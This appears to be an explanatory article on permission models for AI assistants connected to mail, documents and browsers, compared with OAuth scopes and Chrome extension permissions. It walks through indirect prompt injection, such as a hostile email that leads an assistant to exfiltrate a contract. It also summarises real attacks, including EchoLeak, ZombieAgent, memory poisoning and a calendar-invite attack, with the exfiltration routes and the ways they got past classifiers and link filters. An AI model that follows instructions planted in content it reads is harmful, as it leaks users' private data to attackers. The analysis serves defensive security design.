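# Permission models for AI assistants that read email, documents and web content

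## What does an AI assistant need permission for?

An AI assistant, which many papers call an agent, is a language model that uses tools and account access to carry out a user's requests. A user might connect one to a mailbox, a document store and a browser, then ask it to find a message or update a file. A permission model is the set of rules for what the assistant may read and do, who decides, and when. Phones have had permission models for apps for years, as have browsers for extensions. An assistant poses an additional problem because it has its user's access rights and also reads text written by strangers, which can change what it does next.

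Without tools, a model can only give advice. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. This wastes the user's time, as Granados says, but it also means the user sees every step and can stop at one that looks odd. Once the assistant has tools, something else has to provide that check.

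### How a request becomes action

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe assistants as models that act for users "by calling tools in a loop". A tool is a single operation the model can call, such as "search mail" or "send mail". OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of available tools.
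2. The model returns a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus its inputs: "send mail", say, with an address and a body.
3. The application's own code runs the operation with those inputs.
4. The application sends the model a second request that includes the tool's output.
5. The model returns a final answer or more tool calls, and in the latter case the loop goes round again.

The model only produces text. Ordinary code connects to the mail server in step 3, using the user's credentials, and can also block the call. The result returned in step 4 is usually text as well, so the body of an email reaches the model the same way a weather report does and sits in the same input as the user's request. The tool descriptions are also text that the model reads, because the system places them among the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. By default, the model's output determines when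 tools are called and how many.

Vendors usually bundle tools into connectors, which link an assistant to an outside service. Some vendors call them apps or plugins. A common way to build a connector is with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program, often run by a third party, that offers tools to an assistant through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, sets out the rules for tools. The assistant's application requests the server's list of tools, passes it to the model, and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The list may change over time, and a server may shorten it to match the access a user has granted.

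The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled". It also says a human "SHOULD" be able to deny tool calls, which in technical standards is a recommendation, not a requirement. The protocol's architecture description makes the host, the application in which the assistant runs, responsible for enforcing consent. Two assistants can therefore use the same connector with very different checks.

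### Grants, scopes and least privilege

The code in step 3 needs some way to prove that it acts for the user. Handing over the user's password is a crude way to do this, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems it causes. The outside service has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, for as long as the password lasts. The user also cannot revoke one service's access without changing the password, which revokes access for all of them.

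An OAuth grant is a user's consent for one service to use an account at another without the user's password. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. To connect an assistant to a mailbox, the user signs in on the mail provider's own page and approves the assistant's request. The provider then issues the assistant's application an access token, a string that represents a specified range of access for a specified time. The application sends the token with each request, and the mail server checks it before answering. Many providers also issue a refresh token, which the application can use to get a new access token when the old one expires. The user doesn't have to be present for this, so one approval can remain in effect long after the request that prompted it.

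A grant's scope is the range of access it names, such as reading mail but not sending it. The provider defines the scopes it offers and may grant a narrower one than the application requested, provided it tells the application. A scope describes a kind of operation but doesn't record what the user wanted done, so a token for reading mail can be used to summarize this morning's messages or to search for bank statements next spring.

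That is hard to reconcile with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its present job needs. Christodorescu and colleagues write that if a program has to read one piece of data, the policy should deny it permission to write, to delete or to see any other data. They pair this with complete mediation, the principle that the system should check every request afresh rather than rely on an earlier approval, since circumstances may have changed.

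A phone app can come close to least privilege because its developer knows the job in advance and can list the permissions at installation. An assistant has no fixed job. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser assistant to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their projects. The right policy would let the assistant open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block access to the rest of GitLab and of the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes again, and text from the page is already in the model's input.

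### An inbox with one hostile message

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise 40 unread messages and file the invoices in a shared folder. Thirty-nine are ordinary, but in the other, a stranger asks the assistant to find a contract in the document store and send it to an outside address. The assistant has a mail connector and a document connector, and it can use the user's browser.

| Tool | Credential behind it | Does the request need it? |
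|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | OAuth token for the mailbox, scope for reading | Yes |
| Send mail | Same token, scope for sending | No |
| Search and read documents | OAuth token for the document store, scope for reading | Only to find the folder |
| Save a file | Same token, scope for writing | Yes, in one folder |
| Open and use web pages | The browser's signed-in session | No |

The model first calls the mail search. The application's code fetches the messages with the mailbox token and returns all 40 as text, including the stranger's. The model might then write a line in the summary noting that somebody has asked for a contract. Or it might make calls to search the documents, read the contract and send it. The code can run all three calls because each falls within a scope that the user approved, and the mail server receives a valid token for sending. The contract could therefore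 be sent without anyone stealing a password or breaking a rule of OAuth.

Security engineers call this result exfiltration, meaning that private data reaches someone who should not have it. Removing the "send mail" tool for the duration of this request would block the most obvious route, but the assistant must still be able to write to the shared folder. If outsiders can open that folder, saving a private message there also exfiltrates it. The request needs both tools used in this second route, so neither can be removed.

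### Reading, acting and influence

An assistant's "access" to an inbox involves three permissions, though people tend to speak of it as one. The first lets the application read a source, so that messages may enter the model's input. The second lets it perform an action, such as sending mail. The third lets a source influence an action, so that the text of a message may affect whether mail is sent, to whom, and with what attachments.

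The user gave the assistant permission to read by asking for the summary, and permission to send when they connected the mailbox and approved the scope for sending. Nobody asked the user about the third permission, which would let a stranger choose the recipient. The consent principle in Model Context Protocol (2025) requires users to consent explicitly to "all data access and operations", which covers reading and acting. A user could agree to both in general terms without deciding whether a stranger may choose the recipient.

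An assistant would be useless if nothing it read could influence what it did. The text of an invoice ought to determine its file name. A colleague's message might properly ask for the contract to go to an outside law firm, and the user might want the assistant to send it. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about their GitLab case, where an assistant summarising one issue may learn from the page that the issue depends on another. A tool's documentation also has to influence the model for the model to learn to use the tool. They compare the problem to policing programs that load new code while they run, which remains hard. A workable permission would probably have to be quite narrow, such as "this invoice may determine the file name and nothing else".

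Untrusted content is text, images or files that someone other than the user or the assistant's operator could have written. All 40 messages are untrusted, including the harmless ones, because anyone who knows the email address can write to it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the writer's instructions when the model reads it. Indirect prompt injection, the kind that matters here, is placed in emails, documents or web pages, so the writer doesn't need access to the assistant.

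David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent it by keeping the form's text in a slot where the database engine can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no such slot, since it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. Training and marking outside text can make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely. He advises designers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to the model's tools, which for an inbox assistant means everything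 in the table above.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on other people's instructions long before language models existed. In the standard account, *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to the file because of its license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

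Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none work. The compiler could reject files in other directories, but users had good reasons to name them. It could reject anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some callers might have a right to write there. It could reject the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. In his analysis, the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its caller and its licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. The engineers added a way to switch between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources of authority.

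His own remedy is the capability, a single item that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A caller who wants output in a file must hand over the capability for that file, and a caller with no right to the billing file doesn't have one for it.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, applies the analysis to assistants in browsers. The assistant acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session, but the web page determines what it acts on, and nothing checks whether the user meant that authority to be used on that target. Hossen studies approvals that give a third party access to an account, and argues that a request for a summary authorises none of them. By the same reasoning, the inbox request doesn't authorise the assistant to send any mail. The user's token lets the assistant send the contract, but the stranger chose the contract and its recipient.

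Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output for separate purposes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A programmer can't do the same for an AI assistant, because the user's request and the stranger's message go into one prompt, and the resulting tool call doesn't show which of them caused it. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only limit the damage from this one.

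Checking the caller's identity does not help much either. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a handle (an identifier a server issues for something like a shopping basket) is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. This helps against a stranger who guesses an identifier, but an assistant working in the user's inbox makes calls with the user's own token, so they pass the check.

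David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A model that has read the stranger's message therefore can't send the contract, because the stranger has no right to send it. But taken literally, the rule also blocks half of the job the user asked for, putting the invoices in the shared folder, because the suppliers who sent them have no right to write there.

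### Where a gate could stand

A gate is any point where a person or ordinary code can stop the assistant from reading or doing something. A gate can go in any of six places.

- At installation, the user or a company's administrator chooses the connectors and approves their scopes. The inbox assistant acquired its power to send mail here.
- In the store, the platform that lists a connector can check it before listing it, and again later.
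- At the single action, the application can pause between steps 2 and 3 of the loop and show the user the call, with its recipient and attachment.
- At the level of the task, the application can derive a smaller set of permissions from the request and drop them when the request is finished. For the inbox that would mean reading mail and writing to one folder.
- On the data flow, the application can label data by source and secrecy, and its code can then block a call that would carry the contract outside or let a stranger's text fill in the address.
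- In the browser or at the website, the browser can restrict where the assistant may use the signed-in session, and the website can demand evidence that the user authorised a particular request.

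## How does prompt injection turn a granted permission against the user?

In the inbox example, the mail server sends the contract to a stranger because the user approved the scope for sending mail. Prompt injection changes what the assistant does with access the user has already granted, rather than giving the attacker new access, and nothing in the request to the server reveals the change.

A log of the assistant's calls would also look ordinary, since the assistant searches the document store most days and the user often writes to outside addresses. Someone who knew what the user had asked for would find the email odd, but the mail server can't check the email against that request because the request went only to the model.

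Narrower scopes help only if the attacker needs something outside them. If the user had never connected the document store, the contract would be safe, but a mailbox alone contains plenty worth stealing. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of an email in which the attacker asks the assistant to forward password resets to the attacker's address and then delete them. The attacker can often use a reset to take over the account, even if the user never connected that account to the assistant.

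### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can steal data through an assistant when three conditions hold together:

- The assistant can read private data.
- Text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- The assistant can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

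He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads strangers' mail has nothing to leak if it can't access anything private, and one that reads private files won't encounter a stranger's instruction to leak them if it never takes in outside text. The inbox assistant meets all three conditions, some of them in several ways.

| Part of the assistant | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
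|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Search and read documents | Yes | If outsiders can share or edit files | No |
| Save a file | No | No | If outsiders can open the folder |
| Open and use web pages | Yes, on signed-in sites | Yes | Yes |
| Show a reply on screen | No | No | If the reply can contain images or links |

The mailbox meets the first two conditions because strangers write to it and it holds the user's private correspondence. A user who wants summaries of incoming mail can't remove either condition, so the only one left to remove is the assistant's ability to send data out. The browser meets all three conditions on its own. Willison describes the same problem in a connector, the official MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store code. The server could read private code as well as public issues, which anyone can file,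 and it could publish changes in a way that exposed the private code.

Showing a reply, the last row of the table, is easy to overlook as a permission. If the application displays images, the user's browser fetches each one from a web address, and that address can contain data. Willison counts loading an image as a way for data to get out, and even a link that the user might click.

His conditions cover theft, but an assistant can do other harm. Even if the inbox assistant couldn't send anything, the hostile message could make it put a false bank account number in an invoice summary, and the user might send money to that account. The assistant might also file the wrong documents in the shared folder.

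### Four cases in shipped products

By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 reports of this kind of attack against products in use, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The four cases below all involve mail or calendars. Security companies publicised all four, and they tend to use alarming language because they have products to sell. But the vendors of the affected products patched the flaws, which supports the basic facts.

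Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Excel and Teams. To answer a question, it retrieves relevant messages and files that the user can open and adds them to the model's input. In EchoLeak, a flaw that the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025, those messages could include an email from an attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user did not have to click on anything. The attack needed only Copilot's permission to read, not permission to send mail. The data leaked through an image that loaded automatically in Copilot's reply.

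The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) was meant to detect prompt injection but missed the email. Copilot also removed certain links from its replies, but not links in every format. Copilot's page could load content only from an approved list of sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on that list that would pass the data on.

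Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. It also wrote, in a report on Cato Networks' site (2025), that to its knowledge no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. If that is right, customers depended entirely on Microsoft to stop it.

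The second case involves ChatGPT, whose connectors let it read a user's Gmail. In an attack that the security company Radware calls ZombieAgent, the attacker first emails the user. When the user next asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox, including the attacker's email, and sends out private data by opening web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes this as a combination of two abilities. The user had granted the first, reading the mailbox, while the second, opening web pages, was built into ChatGPT. The web requests came from OpenAI's servers, so they left no trace on the user's computer. In one variant, ChatGPT also collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same message to them.

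Radware had disclosed a similar attack, ShadowLeak, earlier in September 2025. It worked against Deep Research, a research assistant within ChatGPT. The earlier attacks had ChatGPT add stolen data to a web address before opening it, so OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. Radware then found a way to leak data through addresses that ChatGPT opened exactly as the attacker had written them. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, this took only "modest effort". Radware reported the new attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware doesn't explain the fix, but Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes a limit on opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions.

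In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported a flaw in Google's assistant, Gemini, that could be exploited without access to mail or the web. Gemini reads a user's calendar to answer questions about the day ahead, and Google Calendar often adds an invitation as soon as it arrives. Miggo's researchers put instructions in the description of an event and invited the target to it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack then leaked summaries of the target's private meetings by putting them in a new event. The attack used the permissions to read and create events. A calendar assistant can hardly work without either, and few users would think of "create event" as a way to send data to a stranger.

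Google patched the flaw. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) also recommends a setting that keeps invitations off the calendar until the user responds to them. The setting reduces the untrusted content that Gemini reads, although an invitation the user accepts would still be added to the calendar.

The newest case returns to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2026 Cato AI Labs, the research team of Cato Networks, described three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. Press accounts of the research, including Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), describe the same starting point as EchoLeak: a hostile email sits unread in the inbox, and Copilot takes it in while working on an ordinary request. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* gives the three ways out:

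- Copilot put data into the address of an image in its reply, and the request for the image reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine.
- Copilot saved a file to the user's own storage. Microsoft's background processes then followed a link in the file, between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, though the user never opened it.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly, from an environment that blocks outgoing traffic according to Microsoft's documentation.

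Cato reported these flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no real attack that used them. The saved file matters most for the inbox example, where the user wants the assistant to save invoices. In the table above, saving a file counts as a way for data to leave only if outsiders can open the folder. ReLeak could work even with a private folder, because another Microsoft service read the file and contacted the outside on its own.

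An attacker can also put the instructions in a link rather than in an email. Varonis, another security company, found a flaw of this kind in Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that a single click on the link was enough to expose emails, meeting details and sign-in codes.

### Closing the way out

Willison writes that vendors usually respond to such attacks by closing the route through which data left. OpenAI's limit on links from emails is an example. The model may still follow the stranger's instruction and try to open the link, but the application blocks it. Security engineers call this deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code makes the check and returns the same result whatever the model has read.

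But the vendor first has to find every route through which data can leave. In EchoLeak and in ReLeak's image attack, the data left through one of Microsoft's own services. Each fix closed a known route, and the vendor still had to discover the next. Willison points out that users who combine connectors from several companies are worse off because no single vendor sees the whole combination.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, Deep Research and file downloads. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research still found a way past it. ChatGPT can preview a web page in a sandbox, which should isolate the page from everything else, but pop-up windows could escape from it.

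OpenAI patched that flaw too. It was a mistake in ordinary web code, which programmers know how to fix. They have no comparable fix for a model that follows instructions in the text it reads, so closing routes still seems the better use of effort, even if the list of routes is never complete. But a user who turns on Lockdown Mode loses several of the features that make a connected assistant useful.

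### Content that changes after approval

When a user gives an assistant access to a mailbox or shared document, the permission also covers content added later, which the user can't have approved. A mailbox connected in January may receive a hostile message in June, and a supplier can edit a shared document the day after the user tells the assistant to rely on it.

A web server can respond differently to each request. If it can recognise an assistant's request, it can send one text to the assistant and another to a person's browser. The user could then open the page, see nothing wrong, and learn little about what the assistant had read. Email allows a cruder version of this. Radware notes that an attacker can write instructions in white text on a white background or put them in a footer that people skip. The model receives all of the text even though the user sees a harmless message.

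Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with programs that load new code. Web pages are the most familiar example, and browsers have several ways to contain what a page loads. One rule limits which outside scripts a page may load, and another limits the data those scripts can reach. Under a third, Subresource Integrity, the page's developer records a fingerprint of the script they approved. The browser recomputes the fingerprint when it loads the script and rejects the script if the fingerprints differ.

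These protections rely on knowing where the code came from and being able to confine it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that assistants lack both. It is hard to establish the source of an instruction once it is in the prompt, and the available ways to confine it work only sometimes. Website owners also choose which scripts to include, whereas users often give an assistant a vague request and expect it to find out the rest. A fingerprint might suit a connector's tool descriptions, which seldom need to change, but it would be useless for an inbox, which exists to receive new text.

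Some assistants have a memory where they keep notes about the user between conversations, and an attacker who can write to it can add an instruction that takes effect later. In Radware's demonstration, the user shared a file with ChatGPT once. Instructions in the file created new entries in ChatGPT's memory, and from then on ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats.

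OpenAI had foreseen part of this attack and set two rules against it. A chat that had used connectors could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that it found in memory. Radware discovered that a chat could still read memory first and use connectors afterwards. One of the planted memory entries avoided the second rule by directing ChatGPT to an email from the attacker for its instructions.

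Radware also used this method to alter a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful medical advice without requiring any data to be sent out. In August 2026, Varonis described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, CoSnitch combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory, and Microsoft has patched it. Withdrawing an assistant's permissions at the end of each task would not remove a planted memory entry, which would still be there when the next task began with its own permissions.

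### What training and filters can do

Developers can also try to keep the model from following an attacker's instructions. They train it to give less weight to instructions in outside text than to the user's request, and they add filters, such as the classifier in Copilot, that inspect text before the model acts on it.

Training and filters have several advantages. A rule about links can't distinguish a false bank account number from a real one, but a model might detect that a supplier's details have suddenly changed. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the difference between a harmful injection and a useful change of plan depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it alters the task. Telling them apart often requires a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule. Training and filters also leave the assistant's features intact and don't interrupt the user.

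Filters probably work best against attackers who send the same message to many people. There is some evidence that such attackers now target AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. A filter that recognises common wordings could stop many of these emails, and an attacker content with easy targets may not bother to find out why they failed.

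An adaptive attacker studies a defence and revises the attack until it gets through, as researchers did with EchoLeak and ZombieAgent. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that defences which depend on the model recognising malicious instructions can be brittle against such attackers. Models represent text as long lists of numbers that can vary by tiny amounts, and attackers can use automated search to find wording that looks harmless but still has the effect they want. If the target is a commercial product, they can also practise on their own account, so the victim may receive only the version that works.

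Success rates are hard to compare without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which defences were on. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of filters whose makers claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks. On 29 September 2025 Radware sent an improved version of ZombieAgent to Bugcrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, and claimed a 100% success rate. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day. Radware doesn't say how many attempts it made, and its figure applies to ChatGPT as it was then, with the ban on altering addresses in place.

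Figures like these can both be true, because a filter may catch 95% of a collection of known attacks and still miss one carefully tuned attack every time. The catch rate on known attacks is relevant to bulk phishing, but a company with valuable secrets should worry more about the tuned attack. ReLeak establishes that three attacks got past Copilot's 2026 protections against prompt injection, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

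### A small failure rate in a large inbox

Even a low success rate adds up when the attacker can try repeatedly. If each hostile message succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates in the table are assumed, not measured. The first corresponds to a filter that catches 95% of attacks. The second comes from Christodorescu and colleagues' example of a check that correctly refuses access 99% of the time.

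| Chance that one hostile message succeeds | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The columns count hostile messages. An inbox that receives thousands of messages a year may contain only a few hostile ones, so one person's risk could be much lower than the right-hand column suggests. But if an attacker sends one message to each of an organisation's 10,000 employees, a 0.1% success rate means about ten successes on average, and the attacker may need only one.

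The formula also simplifies by treating attempts as independent. A thousand copies of one message may all fail for the same reason, or all succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

People accept spam filters that miss one message in a hundred because each miss wastes only a few seconds. Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" for security because a single miss can do far more harm. The extent of the harm depends on what the assistant can do at that moment. If it can only write the user a plain-text summary without links or images, the summary may be misleading. If it can also search the document store and send mail, it could email a contract from that store to the attacker.

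## How do browser-extension permissions work, and where does the comparison with AI assistants fail?

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, such as ad blocking or page translation. They raise a similar problem to AI assistants because they can work inside the user's signed-in accounts while reading pages that strangers wrote. Chrome limits extensions mainly through permissions that the developer lists and the user accepts at installation.

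An ordinary extension, with no language model, could do part of the inbox job. For example, it could look for attachments labelled "invoice" on a webmail site and save them to a folder on a document site.

### What the developer declares and the user accepts

Every Chrome extension includes a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the access the extension needs. Google's guide to declaring permissions separates access to browser functions, known as API permissions, from access to websites, known as host permissions. The invoice extension's manifest might look like this:

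| Manifest entry | What it covers | Invoice extension |
|---|---|---|
| `permissions` | Browser functions, such as cookies, history or storage | Storage, to remember which invoices it has filed |
| `host_permissions` | Websites whose data the extension can read or change | The webmail site |
| `content_scripts.matches` | Websites where the extension's scripts run inside the page | The webmail site |
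| `optional_host_permissions` | Websites the extension may ask for later | The document site |

Some functions require two types of permission. To read a site's cookies, which often keep a user signed in, an extension needs both the cookies permission and host permission for that site. Chrome blocks calls that aren't covered by the permissions an extension has declared, so an extension that never declared access to browsing history can't read it, even if an attacker takes over its code.

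When a user installs an extension, Chrome warns them about its more sensitive permissions. *Extension Permissions*, internal documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains how Chrome keeps the list of warnings short. Relatively harmless permissions, such as storage, have no warning. If one permission includes another, Chrome shows only the warning for the wider one. For example, an extension that can read the user's whole history can already work out their most visited sites, so a second warning would add little.

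Developers can also make some permissions optional, so that the extension requests them only when the user needs them. Google requires each request to follow a user action, such as clicking a button. The invoice extension could ask for access to the document site when the user first clicks "save to shared folder", so that the user can easily see why it needs access. But the extension then keeps the permission, and even if it gives the permission up, Chrome usually restores it on request without asking the user again.

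A permission called `activeTab` is much narrower. It gives an extension access to the page the user is viewing, but only after the user invokes the extension, for example by clicking its button or choosing it from a menu. Chrome withdraws the access when the user moves to another site or closes the tab. Google gives the example of a web-clipping extension, which has to read a page only when the user wants to save it. Without `activeTab`, the extension would need permanent access to every site, and anyone who compromised it would get the same access. With `activeTab`, an attacker would have to wait for the user to invoke the extension and could then access only that tab.

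Users can also withhold access to sites that the developer listed as required. Chromium calculates what remains as an intersection of sets:

current access = active ∩ (required ∪ optional) ∩ granted by the user at runtime

"Active" permissions are those the extension currently holds. The formula protects users who grant too much. If an extension asks for the maps section of a site and the user allows the whole site, the extension gets only the maps section.

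### Updates and remote code

Extensions update automatically, so the version a user accepted may not be the one running a month later. When an update needs more access, Chrome may disable the extension until the user agrees. Chromium compares the permission warnings, not the permissions, so an update installs without a prompt if it adds only permissions that have no warning or that a broader existing permission already covers. An update can also restore a permission without a prompt if the user installed an earlier version that had it.

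Developers can lose users when they have to ask for consent again. After Samuel Maddock added one required permission to his Chrome extension, he lost 50,000 users over a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day (*I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*). This is one developer's experience, but it suggests why a developer might request broad access in the first version to avoid asking again. Google recommends optional permissions partly because adding them in an update never disables the extension.

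An extension could once change without an update, by loading scripts from its developer's server. Google's *Manifest V3*, an overview of the current extension platform, explains that this let extensions run code the store had not reviewed. Developers must now include all of an extension's code in the package they submit. Extensions can still download data, so the invoice extension could fetch a list of suppliers' names every morning, but not a new script for handling their invoices.

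Data and code can be hard to tell apart, because a list of commands can do the same work as a script. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* therefore says the store may reject an extension that includes an interpreter for complex remote commands, "even if those commands are fetched as data". The underlying principle, according to a Chrome Web Store notice to developers, is that a reviewer should be able to work out everything an extension does from the submitted code.

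There are a few exceptions. According to Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations*, script managers may run code that the user supplies if the user has turned on developer mode. Extensions with debugging access can also run remote code, but Chrome shows a warning bar while they do, and closing the bar ends the session.

### How well the permissions have worked

The manifest limits an extension only as tightly as its developer chooses. In *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions*, Rana and Nagda (2014) downloaded 10,047 of the most popular Chrome extensions and managed to scan 9,558, comparing the permissions in each manifest with the functions that the extension's background scripts used. By their count, 4,602 extensions (48%) requested at least one permission they didn't use. Most of these had only one or two unused permissions, which Rana and Nagda attributed to carelessness,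 but 192 had four or more.

That count may be too high. The scan covered only background scripts, and other parts of an extension, such as its settings page, can also use its permissions. But Rana and Nagda also left out unused permissions they considered harmless, such as showing notifications. The figure is also twelve years old. Google's store now rejects extensions that request permissions they don't use, so the share today could be quite different.

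An extension can also use every permission it requests and still have more access than its job needs. *Apples and Oranges* (Jana, Erlingsson and Ion, 2015) gives the example of a translation extension. The easiest design puts a "translate" button on every page, which requires access to everything the user reads. A menu item that translates only highlighted text would serve many users just as well with far less access. But the developer has to think of that design, and has little reason to, because most users accept whatever an extension requests.

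*Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, examined how phone users respond to such requests. Android at the time also listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept all of them or cancel. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app.

People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 users in a coffee shop. They asked each participant to install a coupon app on their own phone, without revealing that the study was about security. Of the 24 whose attention they could assess, four looked at the permission list, ten knew about it but didn't look (three of them said they used to read it), and ten didn't know it existed.

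Understanding was also poor. Survey respondents saw three permissions and chose what each allowed an app to do. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Still, for a permission to make phone calls, nearly as many people chose "charge purchases to your credit card" as chose the right answer. Felt and colleagues suspected that the large heading above the permission, "Services that cost you money", had misled people.

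Chrome shows fewer warnings than Android did, so its users might do better. Android's warnings did have some effect, since a fifth of the coffee-shop participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that this attentive minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. But a permission system that depends on each user reading the list will fail most users.

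An extension that was safe when installed can also harm a careful user later. On 24 December 2025, an attacker published a malicious version of Trust Wallet's cryptocurrency wallet extension in the Chrome Web Store. Trust Wallet reports that the attacker had obtained the company's source code and the key for uploading new versions. The malicious version passed Google's review and was released automatically, without the company's own checks. It collected the private wallet data of users who opened it and logged in, and the attacker stole about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets. Trust Wallet replaced it with a clean version and promised to repay the victims. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company traced the leaked key to Shai-Hulud, a wider attack on software developers in November.

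Asking users for consent again would probably not have helped. Trust Wallet doesn't mention any new permissions, and the attacker had no obvious need for them, since the extension already handled the data they wanted. The company also says the malicious version referred to code on the attacker's website. If so, Google's reviewers missed something that Manifest V3 bans.

An attacker doesn't need to steal a key. *Botnet in the Browser* (Perrotta and Hao, 2017) describes people buying popular extensions from their developers and adding malicious code in the next update. It also cites Google researchers who classified nearly 10% of Chrome extensions between 2012 and 2015 as malicious, and whose best detection rate was 96.5%. Those figures predate Manifest V3. Store review evidently stops many malicious extensions, but missing even one can be costly, as the Trust Wallet case shows.

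### Which differences are of kind?

The invoice extension and the inbox assistant could hold the same access to the same two sites. The comparison between them still breaks down in several places, though mostly by degree:

| | Browser extension | AI assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Code that a store can review | Tool calls that a model chooses during the task | Degree |
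| Access needed | Mostly known when the developer writes the code | Often clear only once the task is under way | Degree |
| Effect of hostile text | Can exploit a bug | Can change the plan without any bug | Kind |
| Data from several sites | Fixed code determines where it goes | The model's output determines where it goes | Degree |
| Change after approval | New versions, from whoever can publish them | New text, from anyone who can reach the user | Both |

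### Code that reviewers can read

Reviewers can read the invoice extension's code and see every step it might take. They can also read the code for each of the inbox assistant's tools, but they can't see in advance which tools the model will call, in what order, or with what inputs. The assistant's five tools allow 5¹⁰ possible sequences of ten calls, nearly ten million, before counting the inputs. In one of those sequences, it searches the mail, reads the contract and sends it to a stranger, yet reviewers would find nothing wrong in the tools' code.

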